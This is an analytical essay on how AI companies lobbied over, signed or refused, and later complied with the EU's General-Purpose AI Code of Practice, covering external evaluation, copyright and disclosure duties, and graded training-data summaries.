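Firms attacked external evaluation more consistently than any other safety measure. In external evaluation, people outside the company test a model's dangerous capabilities or safeguards. Supporters think a developer about to launch a product should not be the only judge of its safety. Under the second draft, developers were expected to give outside evaluators, on request, enough time, engineering support and computing power, and "non-restrictive" access to the model. The third draft required external assessment both before and after a model went on the market.

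Microsoft objected to mandatory external testing on legal and practical grounds. The Act requires developers to evaluate their models but does not say who must do the testing, and Recital 114 mentions internal and external testing as alternatives. Microsoft argued that the science of evaluation was young, that few outsiders were qualified to assess this kind of risk, and that there was no agreed way to judge whether an external test was valid. It said a mandate would use up limited staff time without clear benefit. It also objected to the emphasis on "white-box" or "grey-box" access, which lets testers examine all or some of a model's internal workings instead of only sending it questions.

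Microsoft's proposed alternative would have encouraged outside testing before release only if the model posed additional risks compared with existing models, the developer lacked the expertise to assess those risks, and the developer could find qualified outsiders. A large developer with its own safety team would never meet the second condition, so the code would hardly ever have encouraged it to let outsiders test a model before release.

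Microsoft's legal argument is reasonable but limited. In February it complained that the copyright section treated recitals as binding duties, and in April it relied on a recital itself. These positions are compatible, since a recital cannot create a duty but can show that lawmakers meant to leave a choice open. The stronger reply to Microsoft is that the code is voluntary, so its drafters could choose a stricter method than the Act requires because a firm that disliked it could show compliance in another way. That reply is somewhat weaker if the AI Office expects firms outside the code to match its contents, as Mätzler believes.

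Google also rejected mandatory third-party assessments, saying they might expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. It added that "independent testing should be preferred", but did not explain how this would differ from third-party testing. The German internet industry association eco warned in its *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that giving outside auditors deep insight into a model could endanger trade secrets and the model's security. It also argued that developers had the expertise and the incentive to do the assessments themselves. Developers do have an incentive to limit risk, but they also have one to release on time, which is the reason for involving outsiders.

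### Assessments before training ends

In the drafts, an adequacy assessment is a developer's report to the AI Office on whether its safety measures are good enough. The second draft called for these reports every six months. Microsoft said that a fixed schedule did not reflect how risky a model was and would divert safety engineers into writing redundant documents. It preferred updates after major changes in a model's risks. Google complained that the reports would keep essential staff from their core work.

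Microsoft also disliked the third draft's revised timetable. Four weeks after telling the Commission that a model met the threshold for systemic risk, a developer would have to submit a forecast of the model's capabilities and possible systemic risks, along with the plan for assessing and reducing those risks.

Suppose a company trains a model from January to the end of June, passing 10^25 operations on 1 March, and releases it in September. The company must notify the Commission by 15 March. The third draft would have required the assessment by 12 April, eleven weeks before training ended and about five months before release.

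Microsoft argued that such an early document would be incomplete and misleading, because a developer learns most about a model's risks from the later stages of training and the evaluations that follow. The association eco saw no reason for a developer to report before development ended. It also said that five working days was an impractical deadline for another adequacy assessment, which covers the company's general safety framework.

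The case for early assessment is that a regulator who first reads about a risk on the day of release cannot do much about it before the public has the model. Giulia Torchio and Samuel Goodgeri (2025) of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, made this point in their brief *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, after the final code dropped adequacy assessments. They noted that the AI Office now gets the full report only when a model is released, and proposed that developers share interim reports earlier. Microsoft's forecast might well be wrong in April, but a rough forecast that a developer later corrects could still be more useful to a regulator than an accurate report that arrives too late.

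### Near-misses and the list of systemic risks

The third draft asked developers to record and report near-misses, which are events that could have become serious incidents but did not. Microsoft wanted this to be voluntary because the Act mentions only serious incidents and the meaning of "near-miss" was unclear. The objection to vagueness is fair, since any failed attempt to misuse a chatbot could arguably count, and a large provider might see thousands of those a day. But safety regulators value near-miss reports because they reveal weaknesses before anyone is hurt. A tighter definition would have met Microsoft's complaint about vagueness without removing the duty.

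The dispute over the list of systemic risks was about which risks developers had to look for. The second draft divided risks into a mandatory group, including nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, and a group of "additional risks for consideration". Firms wanted a short mandatory group. Google asked for a list of risks that a developer could effectively reduce in the model itself. Microsoft and eco singled out "harmful manipulation", which in their view depends mostly on the product a company builds around a model. Microsoft wanted it moved to the optional group.

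The Act regulates models separately from AI systems, which are the finished products that contain them. A bank's customer-service assistant is a system, for example, and the language model inside it may come from another company. Microsoft's broader complaint was that the drafts made model developers evaluate how their models might behave in every relevant product, and monitor them there, although other parts of the Act already covered the products. It also wanted developers to test a model only in the languages they claim to support, not in all major European languages.

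These complaints are about how far a developer's responsibility for harm extends and how much it must spend on finding risks, not about copyright or training data. Removing every copyright duty from the code would not have resolved them.

### What firms asked for on copyright and disclosure

The copyright requests were narrower but involved larger sums. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that firms most disliked the measures in the first two drafts that required developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on third-party datasets and to ensure lawful access to protected works. In its February paper, Microsoft asked the drafters to delete Measures 2.3 and 2.4 of the second draft, arguing that they would reverse the burden of proof by making developers prove their own compliance.

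Kochetkov's point about inspecting training data suggests that the burden of proof often decides who wins a copyright dispute. A developer that had to document the legal status of each dataset would create the evidence that rightsholders now lack. Google wrote that unclear due diligence created "substantial liability risk". It also objected to copyright rules that might apply to training outside Europe.

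Microsoft and Google both asked for less detail in the technical documentation. Microsoft wanted to report the amount of training data in ranges rather than to two significant figures, and to leave out the details of unusual model architectures and the methods used to make synthetic data. It also objected to reporting the computing power a model uses in operation, since the Act mentions only the power used to develop it. Google objected to exact parameter counts and to detailed reporting on its training infrastructure and energy use, which it said would create security vulnerabilities.

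Google complained in the same paper about both the code and the template for the public training-data summary, which the AI Office was preparing separately. The company evidently saw the two as one package. This is some evidence that the disclosure duties affected firms' view of the safety rules, although any lobbyist might naturally put all of a company's complaints in the same two pages.

### Trade associations and Meta

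Stieffatre (2025), in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*, reported that eight digital lobby groups told the Commission in early January that the draft added political or legislative requirements that the Act did not contain. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) stressed the protection of sensitive data and trade secrets in *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a Disruptive Competition Project blog post about an early draft.

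After the third draft, CCIA's de Champris complained about copyright, transparency duties that threatened trade secrets, and burdensome external risk assessments. Elias Papadopoulos of DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, said the draft had improved somewhat but still had problems, such as mandatory third-party assessment before and after release (Kroet, *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*).

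Twelve digital-sector associations then wrote an open letter calling the third draft encouraging but insufficient and its reporting obligations still too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. None of these groups treated copyright as its only concern, and DOT Europe used a safety measure as its example.

The associations partly repeat the views of their largest members, so counting associations would overstate how many independent opponents a measure had. Meta's entry in the register, for example, lists both eco and Bitkom, the German digital industry association, among its memberships. Smaller developers had their own complaints about both copyright and safety. The appliedAI Institute in Germany regretted that the third draft had removed many concessions to small firms from the copyright section. It also doubted that the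 safety section was as friendly to newcomers as the drafters said, because complying would take substantial money and staff.

Meta criticised the code most strongly. On 4 February 2025, Joel Kaplan, its head of international affairs, called the code "unworkable and infeasible" at a company event in Brussels and said it created unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source models. Kaplan did not mention copyright in the remarks Stieffatre reports.

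Copyright was also not Meta's main argument in the paper it sent to German ministries and members of parliament between 19 May and 13 June. In the text reproduced by Lobbyregister (2026), Meta argued that the EU had made a basic mistake by regulating general-purpose models at all instead of only risky uses of AI. Meta saw no evidence of new risks that would justify the rules. It wrote that improving the code could not solve the problem, and asked the Commission to suspend the Act for at least two years. In its description of the campaign, Meta also asked for better consistency with the copyright directive and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. But because Meta rejected the regulation of models in principle, moving copyright to another document was unlikely to win its support.

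### How the drafts changed

The chairs signed declarations that forbid them to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's permission, so the reasons for particular changes have to be inferred from timing and wording. The table shows what happened to five disputed points.

| Point in dispute | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
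|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets from third parties | Copyright due diligence | Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information | No measure |
| Copyright-infringing use or output | Ban on infringing uses of the model | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output | Proportionate safeguards, and a ban in the terms of use |
| External evaluation | Mandatory | Mandatory before and after release | Mandatory, except for models "similarly safe" to ones that already comply |
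| Adequacy assessments | Every six months | Among others, four weeks after notification | None |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory risk | Optional risk | No tiers, and discrimination not listed by name, but developers must consider risks to fundamental rights |

Between December and March the drafters gave firms much of what they wanted on copyright. The wording of the third draft is close to Google's request of 17 February that due diligence should require only "reasonable efforts". Google may not have caused the change, because the second draft already used "reasonable and proportionate efforts" for lawful access to works, and rightsholders had protested against it in their *Joint letters*. The chairs of the copyright group described their changes as simplification, writing in an introductory note to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that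 it kept the core elements of the earlier drafts in a clearer form.

The same draft moved the discrimination risk to the optional group, a safety change that Google and Microsoft had asked for. Seven members of the European Parliament who had led work on the Act objected that assessing some risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

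The visible concessions in the copyright and safety sections are easier to explain as each drafting group answering its own critics than as a deal in which the drafters softened the copyright section to protect the safety rules. Two law professors wrote the copyright section, and a larger group, mostly computer scientists and AI governance specialists, wrote the safety section. The AI Office had planned to appoint a chair to coordinate the groups but never did. The third draft appeared as four separate documents, and the final code as three chapters with separate authors. The AI Office worked with all the chairs, however, so it could have arranged a trade.

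Peukert's list of meetings shows that at least six AI developers discussed the second draft between 16 January and 20 February 2025: OpenAI, Adobe, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Midjourney. After the third draft came out on 11 March, at least three companies discussed it: Hugging Face, OpenAI and Alibaba. Rightsholders had two meetings on the second draft (the picture agency Getty Images and the German press agency) and three on the third (music publishers, academic publishers and the press agency again).

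The numbers are small, and a company might have stopped asking for meetings because it expected no further changes. Without a comparable list for the safety chairs, Peukert's list cannot show whether companies spent more effort on copyright than on safety. It does show that leading developers took the copyright rules seriously enough to meet the drafter in person, and that rightsholders also had access to him, which qualifies the criticism that only industry had the chairs' attention.

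### Did objections fall after the concessions?

In February Microsoft asked the drafters to rewrite the preamble to the copyright section and delete two measures. By April its only remaining copyright request was about the form of opt-outs. The request is awkwardly worded, but it seems to ask the drafters not to limit opt-outs to robots.txt and new technical standards, a change that would give website owners more freedom. Microsoft had also stopped complaining about the burden of proof. This shift is the clearest sign in the papers that concessions on copyright can end a firm's copyright objection.

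The drafters then dropped the measure on third-party datasets altogether. Bitkom welcomed the change in *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), published the day the final code came out, because it gave developers more legal certainty. The association eco had asked that technical standards for opt-outs other than robots.txt bind developers only after talks that included developers. The final code's conditions for recognising other signals come close to that request.

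In its statement on the final code, *AI Act* (2025), CCIA Europe objected to the rules on complaints and opt-outs and to requirements for search engines, saying that all of these were new and went beyond the Act. The objection has some basis. As Freshfields observed, the drafters had replaced "best efforts" with firm commitments, so between March and July they moved part of the way back towards the rightsholders. The complaint about search engines is weak. In March eco had objected to a rule that an opt-out must not make a work harder to find in search results, and the final code only encourages companies to prevent that.

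Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* attributes the code's delay of about two months partly to the difficulty of finding copyright rules that both developers and the creative industries could accept. This supports the witness's view that copyright was the harder subject. It does not show that developers alone were the obstacle, because rightsholders were as dissatisfied as the firms.

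On safety, too, firms usually dropped an objection once the drafters made a concession. After the drafters removed adequacy assessments, neither CCIA nor Bitkom mentioned them in July. Bitkom praised the safety rules for focusing on results rather than prescribing methods. Its main complaint was now the duty to search continually for any risk a model might conceivably cause. Bitkom thought this duty was stricter than before and feared it would create legal uncertainty, because few established methods existed for finding risks to society and fundamental rights. The drafters had abolished the two tiers of risks that firms had lobbied to reshape, but the open-ended search became a new source of disagreement.

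The final code also dropped protections for whistleblowers, which Torchio and Goodgeri wanted restored. They found that the drafters had made significant concessions in the last few months of the process. According to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), the AI Office was still giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the same period. Microsoft sent the economy ministry two further papers in June. The US government also applied pressure. In April, its mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter against the code. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the mission called the text excessively burdensome and favoured a pause in the Act.

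The drafters kept the external evaluation requirement despite this lobbying, and their one significant concession was an exemption for models "similarly safe" to ones that already comply. Torchio and Goodgeri thought the exemption might have limited effect, since companies want each new model to differ from the last. They also reported that evaluators would get free access to the most capable versions of a model, the kind of access Microsoft had resisted since February. In July, CCIA called the final safety measures too prescriptive and gave external evaluation as its example.

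## Which firms signed the code, and what did the refusals turn on?

In July and August 2025, developers could sign the whole code, some of its chapters or none of it. This choice had consequences, whereas a firm risks little by asking for changes to a draft. Because firms could sign by chapter, their choices test the claim about copyright more directly than the lobbying papers do. A firm that accepted the safety rules but objected to the copyright rules could sign only the Safety and Security chapter, while one that objected most to the safety rules could sign only the Transparency and Copyright chapters.

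xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. No provider on the Commission's list signed the other two chapters without it. This imbalance favours the claim, but it comes from a single company, so the reasons that the leading firms gave matter as much as the count.

### The signatories

The European Commission named the first signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The table shows where the best-known developers stood on the Commission's list in early September 2026, and what each had said in July 2025 about signing.

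| Provider | Chapters signed | Position in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All three | Said the code reinforced safety measures it already had |
| Anthropic | All three | Said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability |
| Google | All three | Worried about copyright, slow approvals and trade secrets |
| Microsoft | All three | Its president, Brad Smith, said it would probably sign |
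| Mistral AI | All three | Had joined a call to delay the Act for two years |
| Amazon | All three | No widely reported statement |
| xAI | Safety and Security only | Supported AI safety, called the copyright provisions over-reach |
| Meta | None | Objected to legal uncertainty and to measures beyond the Act |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | None | No widely reported statement |

By then, 21 organisations had signed the whole code. Besides those in the table, they included IBM, Cohere and several European developers, such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Many of the 21 probably have no model with systemic risk, so they gave up nothing by signing the Safety and Security chapter.

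In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories. By September, eight little-known names, including Cyber Institute and Lawise, had dropped off the list and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission did not explain the changes on its page. None of the leading firms changed position. Meta still had not signed, and xAI had still signed only part of the code, even after 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine them.

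No Chinese developer has signed, although Alibaba had discussed the third draft with Peukert. Copyright is an unlikely reason. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business-news site, reports that Chinese model developers also stayed away from a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which has nothing to do with training data. About 190 organisations had signed that code by August 2026, and Lenovo was the only Chinese-funded company among those named. The analysis suggests that China may restrict exports of developers' most advanced model weights if they sign, while not signing raises their compliance costs in Europe and reduces their influence over the rules.

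### xAI signs one chapter

xAI announced its decision on 31 July 2025 in a post on X. Reuters carried the statement, in which the company said that it supported AI safety and would sign the Safety and Security chapter. It added that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and that the copyright provisions were clearly over-reach.

This is close to what the claim predicts. A frontier developer accepted the safety rules in writing but refused the copyright rules, and gave its dislike of them as a reason. It could have refused everything, as Meta had done 13 days earlier.

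xAI could have left out only the Copyright chapter, but it left out Transparency as well, so copyright cannot have been its only objection. The Transparency chapter consists mainly of the documentation form, on which a provider records technical facts about its model. xAI's choice therefore fits the wider claim, that firms resent disclosure duties as well as copyright duties, better than it fits the narrow claim about copyright alone.

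Although xAI signed only part of the code, it still owes every copyright and disclosure duty in the Act. By leaving out the Copyright chapter, it avoided specific commitments on crawlers, infringing output and complaints, and kept the freedom to propose its own method, but took on the burden of showing that the method was adequate. A company might make that trade because it finds copyright rules intolerable, or only because it thinks it can satisfy the Act more cheaply in its own way. xAI's wording suggests strong dislike, but a post on X takes little effort to write and is weak evidence of motive.

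xAI is also an unusual company on safety. Its owner, Elon Musk, has warned about the dangers of AI for years. Another developer with the same complaint about copyright might have had less enthusiasm for the safety chapter.

### Google signs everything, with complaints

Google said on 30 July that it would sign the whole code. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, the company wrote that the final text came closer to Europe's economic goals than the first drafts, but that the Act and the code still risked slowing AI development in Europe. It cited as examples departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

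Copyright comes first in this list, which matches the weight Google gave it in its February paper to the German finance ministry. Google's complaint is narrower than xAI's, because Google objected to the possibility that the code or its application would go further than EU copyright law, not to the law itself.

Google's worry about slow approvals was probably about the safety work and reports that the code expects before release, since a developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a general-purpose model. Its worry about trade secrets could apply to the documentation form, the training-data summary or outside testing of models. Google's three complaints therefore touch every chapter of the code.

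Google signed the Copyright chapter even though it knew by 30 July that it could leave the chapter out, as xAI did a day later. If the copyright measures had been as burdensome to Google as its complaints suggest, it could have kept the benefits of the other two chapters and shown its compliance with the copyright duty separately. Its decision implies that, on balance, it preferred the code's copyright measures to the uncertainty of another route.

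Google may have felt less free to refuse than this reasoning assumes. Refusing the Copyright chapter alone would have publicly drawn the attention of publishers with grievances against the company. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier also said that providers who did not sign "may be exposed to more regulatory scrutiny", according to Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A signature given under such pressure shows that a firm could tolerate the rules, but not that it agreed with them.

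OpenAI alluded more faintly to the same subject in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, where it asked the EU to consider how its regulation might affect the supply of AI's "raw materials, including energy and training data". But most of the announcement was about business. OpenAI noted that EU member states were among its top markets, said it had applied to join data-centre projects in Europe, and offered partnerships to governments. Those plans gave it good reason to sign all three chapters, whatever it thought of any one of them.

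Anthropic signed the Copyright chapter, although it was in more legal trouble over training data than most of its competitors. Music publishers were suing it over song lyrics, as Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU's AI Code of Practice* pointed out, and it had not yet settled the *Bartz* case over pirated books. Its announcement did not mention copyright. One likely reason it signed is that the chapter governs future conduct, so a firm could promise to keep its crawlers away from pirate sites without admitting anything about its past.

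### Meta refuses every chapter

Meta announced its refusal on 18 July, eight days after the Commission published the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that went far beyond the Act (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He did not name the measures or mention copyright.

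The phrase "legal uncertainty" could well refer to copyright. European courts had not settled what counts as an opt-out or which country's law governs training abroad. Meta also had its own difficulties over data. Music Business Worldwide reported that Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer suing several AI companies, had shown a US congressional hearing that month internal messages indicating that Meta's staff knew they were training on illegally obtained content. But the phrase could equally refer to the safety chapter. Bitkom, of which Meta is a member, had complained a week earlier that the open-ended search for risks would create legal uncertainty.

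Meta's decision not to sign any chapter is better evidence of its objections than the wording of its refusal, and it suggests that copyright was not the only serious one. In the week Meta refused, the Commission confirmed that firms could sign the chapters separately. Meta could have signed only Safety and Security, as xAI later did, and gained the benefits of the code for the duties it minded less, but it signed no chapter then or in the following year.

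Meta has been more specific in its lobbying. Its most direct mention of copyright came in its German campaign in spring 2025, when it asked for the AI Act to be more consistent with the copyright directive. The German parliament's page *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) also records the request. The request also names the Digital Services Act, and nothing in it indicates that Meta would have accepted the safety duties if the AI Act had fitted those two laws better.

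In September 2025, after refusing to sign the code, Meta called for the code, the guidelines on general-purpose models and the "Transparency Templates" to be revised and harmonised, according to the Bundestag's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2026). The templates may include the one for the training-data summary, which would mean Meta also wanted changes to a disclosure duty. But the entry also concerns the Digital Services Act, which has its own templates for transparency reports, so Meta may have meant those instead.

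The fullest account of Meta's position is its *Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025), a paper from December 2025 that it sent to Estonia's justice ministry. Meta asked lawmakers to pause the whole AI Act, not only the rules on high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, it proposed keeping the duties in force from August 2025 but delaying until 2 August 2028, two years later than planned, the article that lets the Commission fine providers. That article covers breaches of the copyright, disclosure and safety duties, so the delay would have weakened enforcement of all three equally.

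Meta's stated reason was that the rules confuse the development of a model with its use. It argued that regulators should address risk where it arises, in the systems that people use. It had made the same argument to German ministries in the spring. The argument applies most strongly to the safety duties, because a provider must assess its model's systemic risks before anybody has built a product with it.

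The paper's section on the AI Act does not mention copyright, but that does not necessarily mean much, because the paper responds to amendments that did not touch copyright. Meta noted that EU case law lets lawmakers add changes to a proposal only if they keep to its essential purpose, and concluded that they could alter the timetable but not introduce substantial new policy. A request to rewrite the copyright duty would have failed that test.

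The training-data question Meta did raise was about personal data. It welcomed a proposed article in the EU's data protection law that would let developers rely on their "legitimate interests" when they process personal data to build AI, and asked lawmakers to simplify the article. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, so its interest in this rule is understandable. Moving copyright out of the AI Act would therefore not have addressed one of Meta's concerns about training data.

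### The "stop the clock" letter

Kaplan defended the refusal by pointing to an open letter in which European business leaders asked the EU to "stop the clock" on the AI Act. They had published it in early July, a few days before the final code came out. According to TipRanks, Kaplan put the number of companies at 44 and named Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP among them. PYMNTS's *Meta Rejects European Commission’s AI Code of Practice, Citing ‘Overreach’* cites Politico's count of 46 leaders, who wanted a two-year pause. The leaders complained that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" EU regulation would make Europe less competitive.

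Most of these companies make cars, aircraft or machinery, run banks or sell software. They use AI in their products and services, but few train general-purpose models, so the duties in Article 53 mostly fall on other firms. The letter shows that opposition to the Act was broad and that much of it came from firms with little reason to care about training data. The letter is poor evidence about the code because its signatories had not seen the final text.

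Mistral, the French AI developer, is the exception, since it signed the letter and trains its own models. It later signed all three chapters of the code. A firm could evidently want the Act delayed and still accept the code while the Act remained in force, so Kaplan's appeal to the letter does not explain Meta's refusal to sign.

The Decoder reported that the Commission declined the request at the time. The Digital Omnibus later postponed the rules on high-risk AI, which gave the manufacturers and banks part of what they wanted, but Meta's request for a delay in fines failed.

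### Other reasons to sign or refuse

Firms may have accepted the safety chapter because it required little that they were not already doing. Anthropic wrote that the code's mandatory safety frameworks, in which a developer explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, build on its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI also pointed to its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, and to the reports on capabilities and risks that it issues with major models. For these companies, the chapter largely made their existing practices a commitment to a regulator.

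If that is right, the signatures are weaker evidence of firms' attitude to safety regulation than the claim needs. A developer that accepts a safety rule matching its current practice might fight a stricter one as hard as it fights copyright rules. The chapter was probably a light burden for the leading laboratories compared with what the drafts had proposed, but it did contain some unwelcome duties. It still required external evaluation after months of lobbying, and Microsoft signed despite having argued against that requirement at length.

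The quarrel between Washington and Brussels doesn't explain why only Meta and xAI held back. In April 2025 President Trump pressed the EU to abandon the AI Act and called its rules "a form of taxation", according to Engadget. That made it easier for an American company to refuse the code in public, and it may have affected how bluntly Kaplan and xAI expressed themselves. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI are also American, and they signed.

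A more specific explanation is that Meta releases its model weights for anyone to download. Kaplan had complained in February that the code hindered Western open-source models. Once a developer has released the weights, it cannot withdraw the model, monitor how people use it or stop them from removing its safeguards. This makes it harder to meet both the safety duties and the copyright measure that requires safeguards against infringing output. The Act's exemption for open-source models does not remove either requirement.

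Mistral also releases the weights of many of its models, and it signed the whole code, so releasing weights does not make the code impossible to accept. Meta may still have found the code more burdensome than Mistral did, because Meta had far more users and therefore more to monitor.

Huxiu lists Meta among the signatories of the EU's later code on labelling AI-generated content. The labelling rules apply to the systems that people use, so signing fits Meta's stated view that the EU should regulate uses of AI rather than models. It also fits the claim that copyright duties drove Meta's earlier refusal, since the labelling code has no copyright chapter. But Meta turned down the Safety and Security chapter, which has no copyright duties either.

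### How much one partial signature can support

Of the eight American and European developers in the table, seven signed the Safety and Security chapter and six signed the Copyright chapter. The difference is xAI, which says it supports AI safety but did not sign the Copyright chapter. If the Commission had offered the code only as a single document, xAI would probably have stayed out, and six of the eight would have signed the safety rules.

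The difference of one firm in eight is small, and it would disappear if xAI had chosen differently for reasons peculiar to Musk. It also doesn't measure how much the six full signatories disliked the copyright measures. Google signed the copyright chapter but objected to part of it in its statement, and other signatories may have had similar complaints that they kept private.

Meta seems to have objected to more than the Act's copyright and disclosure duties. In the papers it sent to governments before and after its refusal, it asked for a pause that would have covered the safety duties too, and argued that the EU should not regulate models at all. Its refusal is therefore not a clear example of a company that resented the copyright and disclosure duties and rejected the safety chapter to avoid endorsing the whole law.

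## How well have firms kept each set of duties since?

Developers' conduct since August 2025 can be used to check what they said when they lobbied over the code and signed or refused it. They probably complied later or more grudgingly with the copyright and disclosure duties if they resented those more than the safety duties. But compliance with the safety duties is harder to observe, because only the AI Office sees most of what a developer does about systemic risk, while anyone can read a training-data summary.

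### A year without fines

In the year before fines became possible, leading developers released new models without a proper training-data summary. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began. Google released Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral released its third-generation models in early December. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reprinted in full the training-data passages from the three companies' model documentation. OpenAI's passage was a single sentence naming public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers. None of the three companies had provided anything close to the detail in the Commission's template.

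All three had signed the whole code, which made the omission look worse. Open Future suggested that they were stalling and waiting for someone else to go first. It also suspected that they did not want to admit that every large developer trains on roughly the same public web data. It argued that a properly completed form would reveal no meaningful trade secrets. If that is right, protecting trade secrets explains little of the delay, though fear of lawsuits still could.

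Google and OpenAI gave a simpler reason, telling Euractiv in January 2026 that they were still working to understand the requirements. The Commission had published the form in July 2025, so by then this was no longer a good excuse.

### How the Dublin audit grades a summary

The most detailed assessment of the summaries comes from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, working with Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) turned the Commission's template into 242 separate checks, such as whether a summary gives the provider's name and whether it gives contact details. An evaluator scores each check 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or too obscure to use. The researchers then weight each score by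 how important they think the question is.

Each check tests one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency grade, which measures how much a summary reveals. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness grade, which measures whether a reader could find, understand and act on the summary. Suppose four equally important checks concern a company's crawler, and the summary covers two clearly, one vaguely and one not at all. That group scores (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or 62.5%. The researchers average such scores and convert the results into letter grades from A+ to F.

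Some scoring choices affect the grades a lot. The template's optional fields count toward the grade, so a firm that does only what the law requires cannot get full marks. Questions that do not apply to a firm do not count. Bria AI, which makes image models, trained only on licensed data, about which the template asks little, and it earned an A for usefulness. A company that crawled the web, used its customers' conversations and generated synthetic text can lose marks on many more questions.

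The scoring has weaknesses too. One person scored each summary and a second checked the result, which is a weaker safeguard than having two people score separately. The published totals also do not quite match the method described. For Apertus, a Swiss open model, a plain average of the section scores gives about 95% for transparency, while the paper reports 92.9%. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, though the difference between an A and a D is still meaningful.

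In January 2026 the researchers looked first for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They found four from smaller developers and a Microsoft file that resembled the template.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
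| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft had not labelled its file as the legally required summary, so the low grade may apply to a document written for another purpose. Even so, the file was poor. In reply to one question about training data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

Two months later Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, argued that if small teams could publish good summaries without being overburdened, rich laboratories could too. The argument is strong on staff time but weaker on the other drawbacks of disclosure, because an open project often publishes its datasets anyway and has less to fear from naming them.

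### From 39 summaries to 80

The leading laboratories published summaries between March and early August 2026, as the date for fines approached. By 7 August the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and thought that 20 more models needed one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one.

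The number of summaries doubled, but the share of models with one stayed at about two thirds. The December total also includes Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-2, which date from 2023 and do not need a summary until August 2027. However, the lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and some entries are debatable. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for its sister model GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is only a modest adaptation of Luna, one summary may cover both.

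The lab had graded 64 of the 80 by December. The table sets two open projects beside the best-known companies.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models listed as missing a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A+ and A | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | 2 | A and B+ | A+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C, with one C+ | D+ | 6 |
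| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| xAI (did not sign the Copyright chapter) | 2 | C+ and C | C | 0 |
| Meta (did not sign the Copyright chapter) | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |

Thirteen of the 64 summaries earned a B+ or better for transparency, and none of the thirteen came from a company in the lower six rows.

### What a C or a D+ reflects

A C usually means the company filled in the form, but with answers too general to be of much use. Most providers, for example, say they trained on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version. The archive grows with each new crawl, so a newspaper that blocked crawlers in 2024 cannot tell whether a model was trained on pages collected before or after the block.

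The most serious gap concerns websites that companies crawled themselves. Providers are supposed to list the top 10% of domains by volume in the template, yet in August the lab had found none that named the sites it crawled. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and Anthropic's summaries gave no information about scraped domains. Some companies, including Mistral, also left out the names of their crawlers, which website owners need in order to block them.

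Companies also lost marks for hedged wording. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content. Readers cannot tell what either company did for a particular model. The lab also complained that xAI's section on illegal content did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

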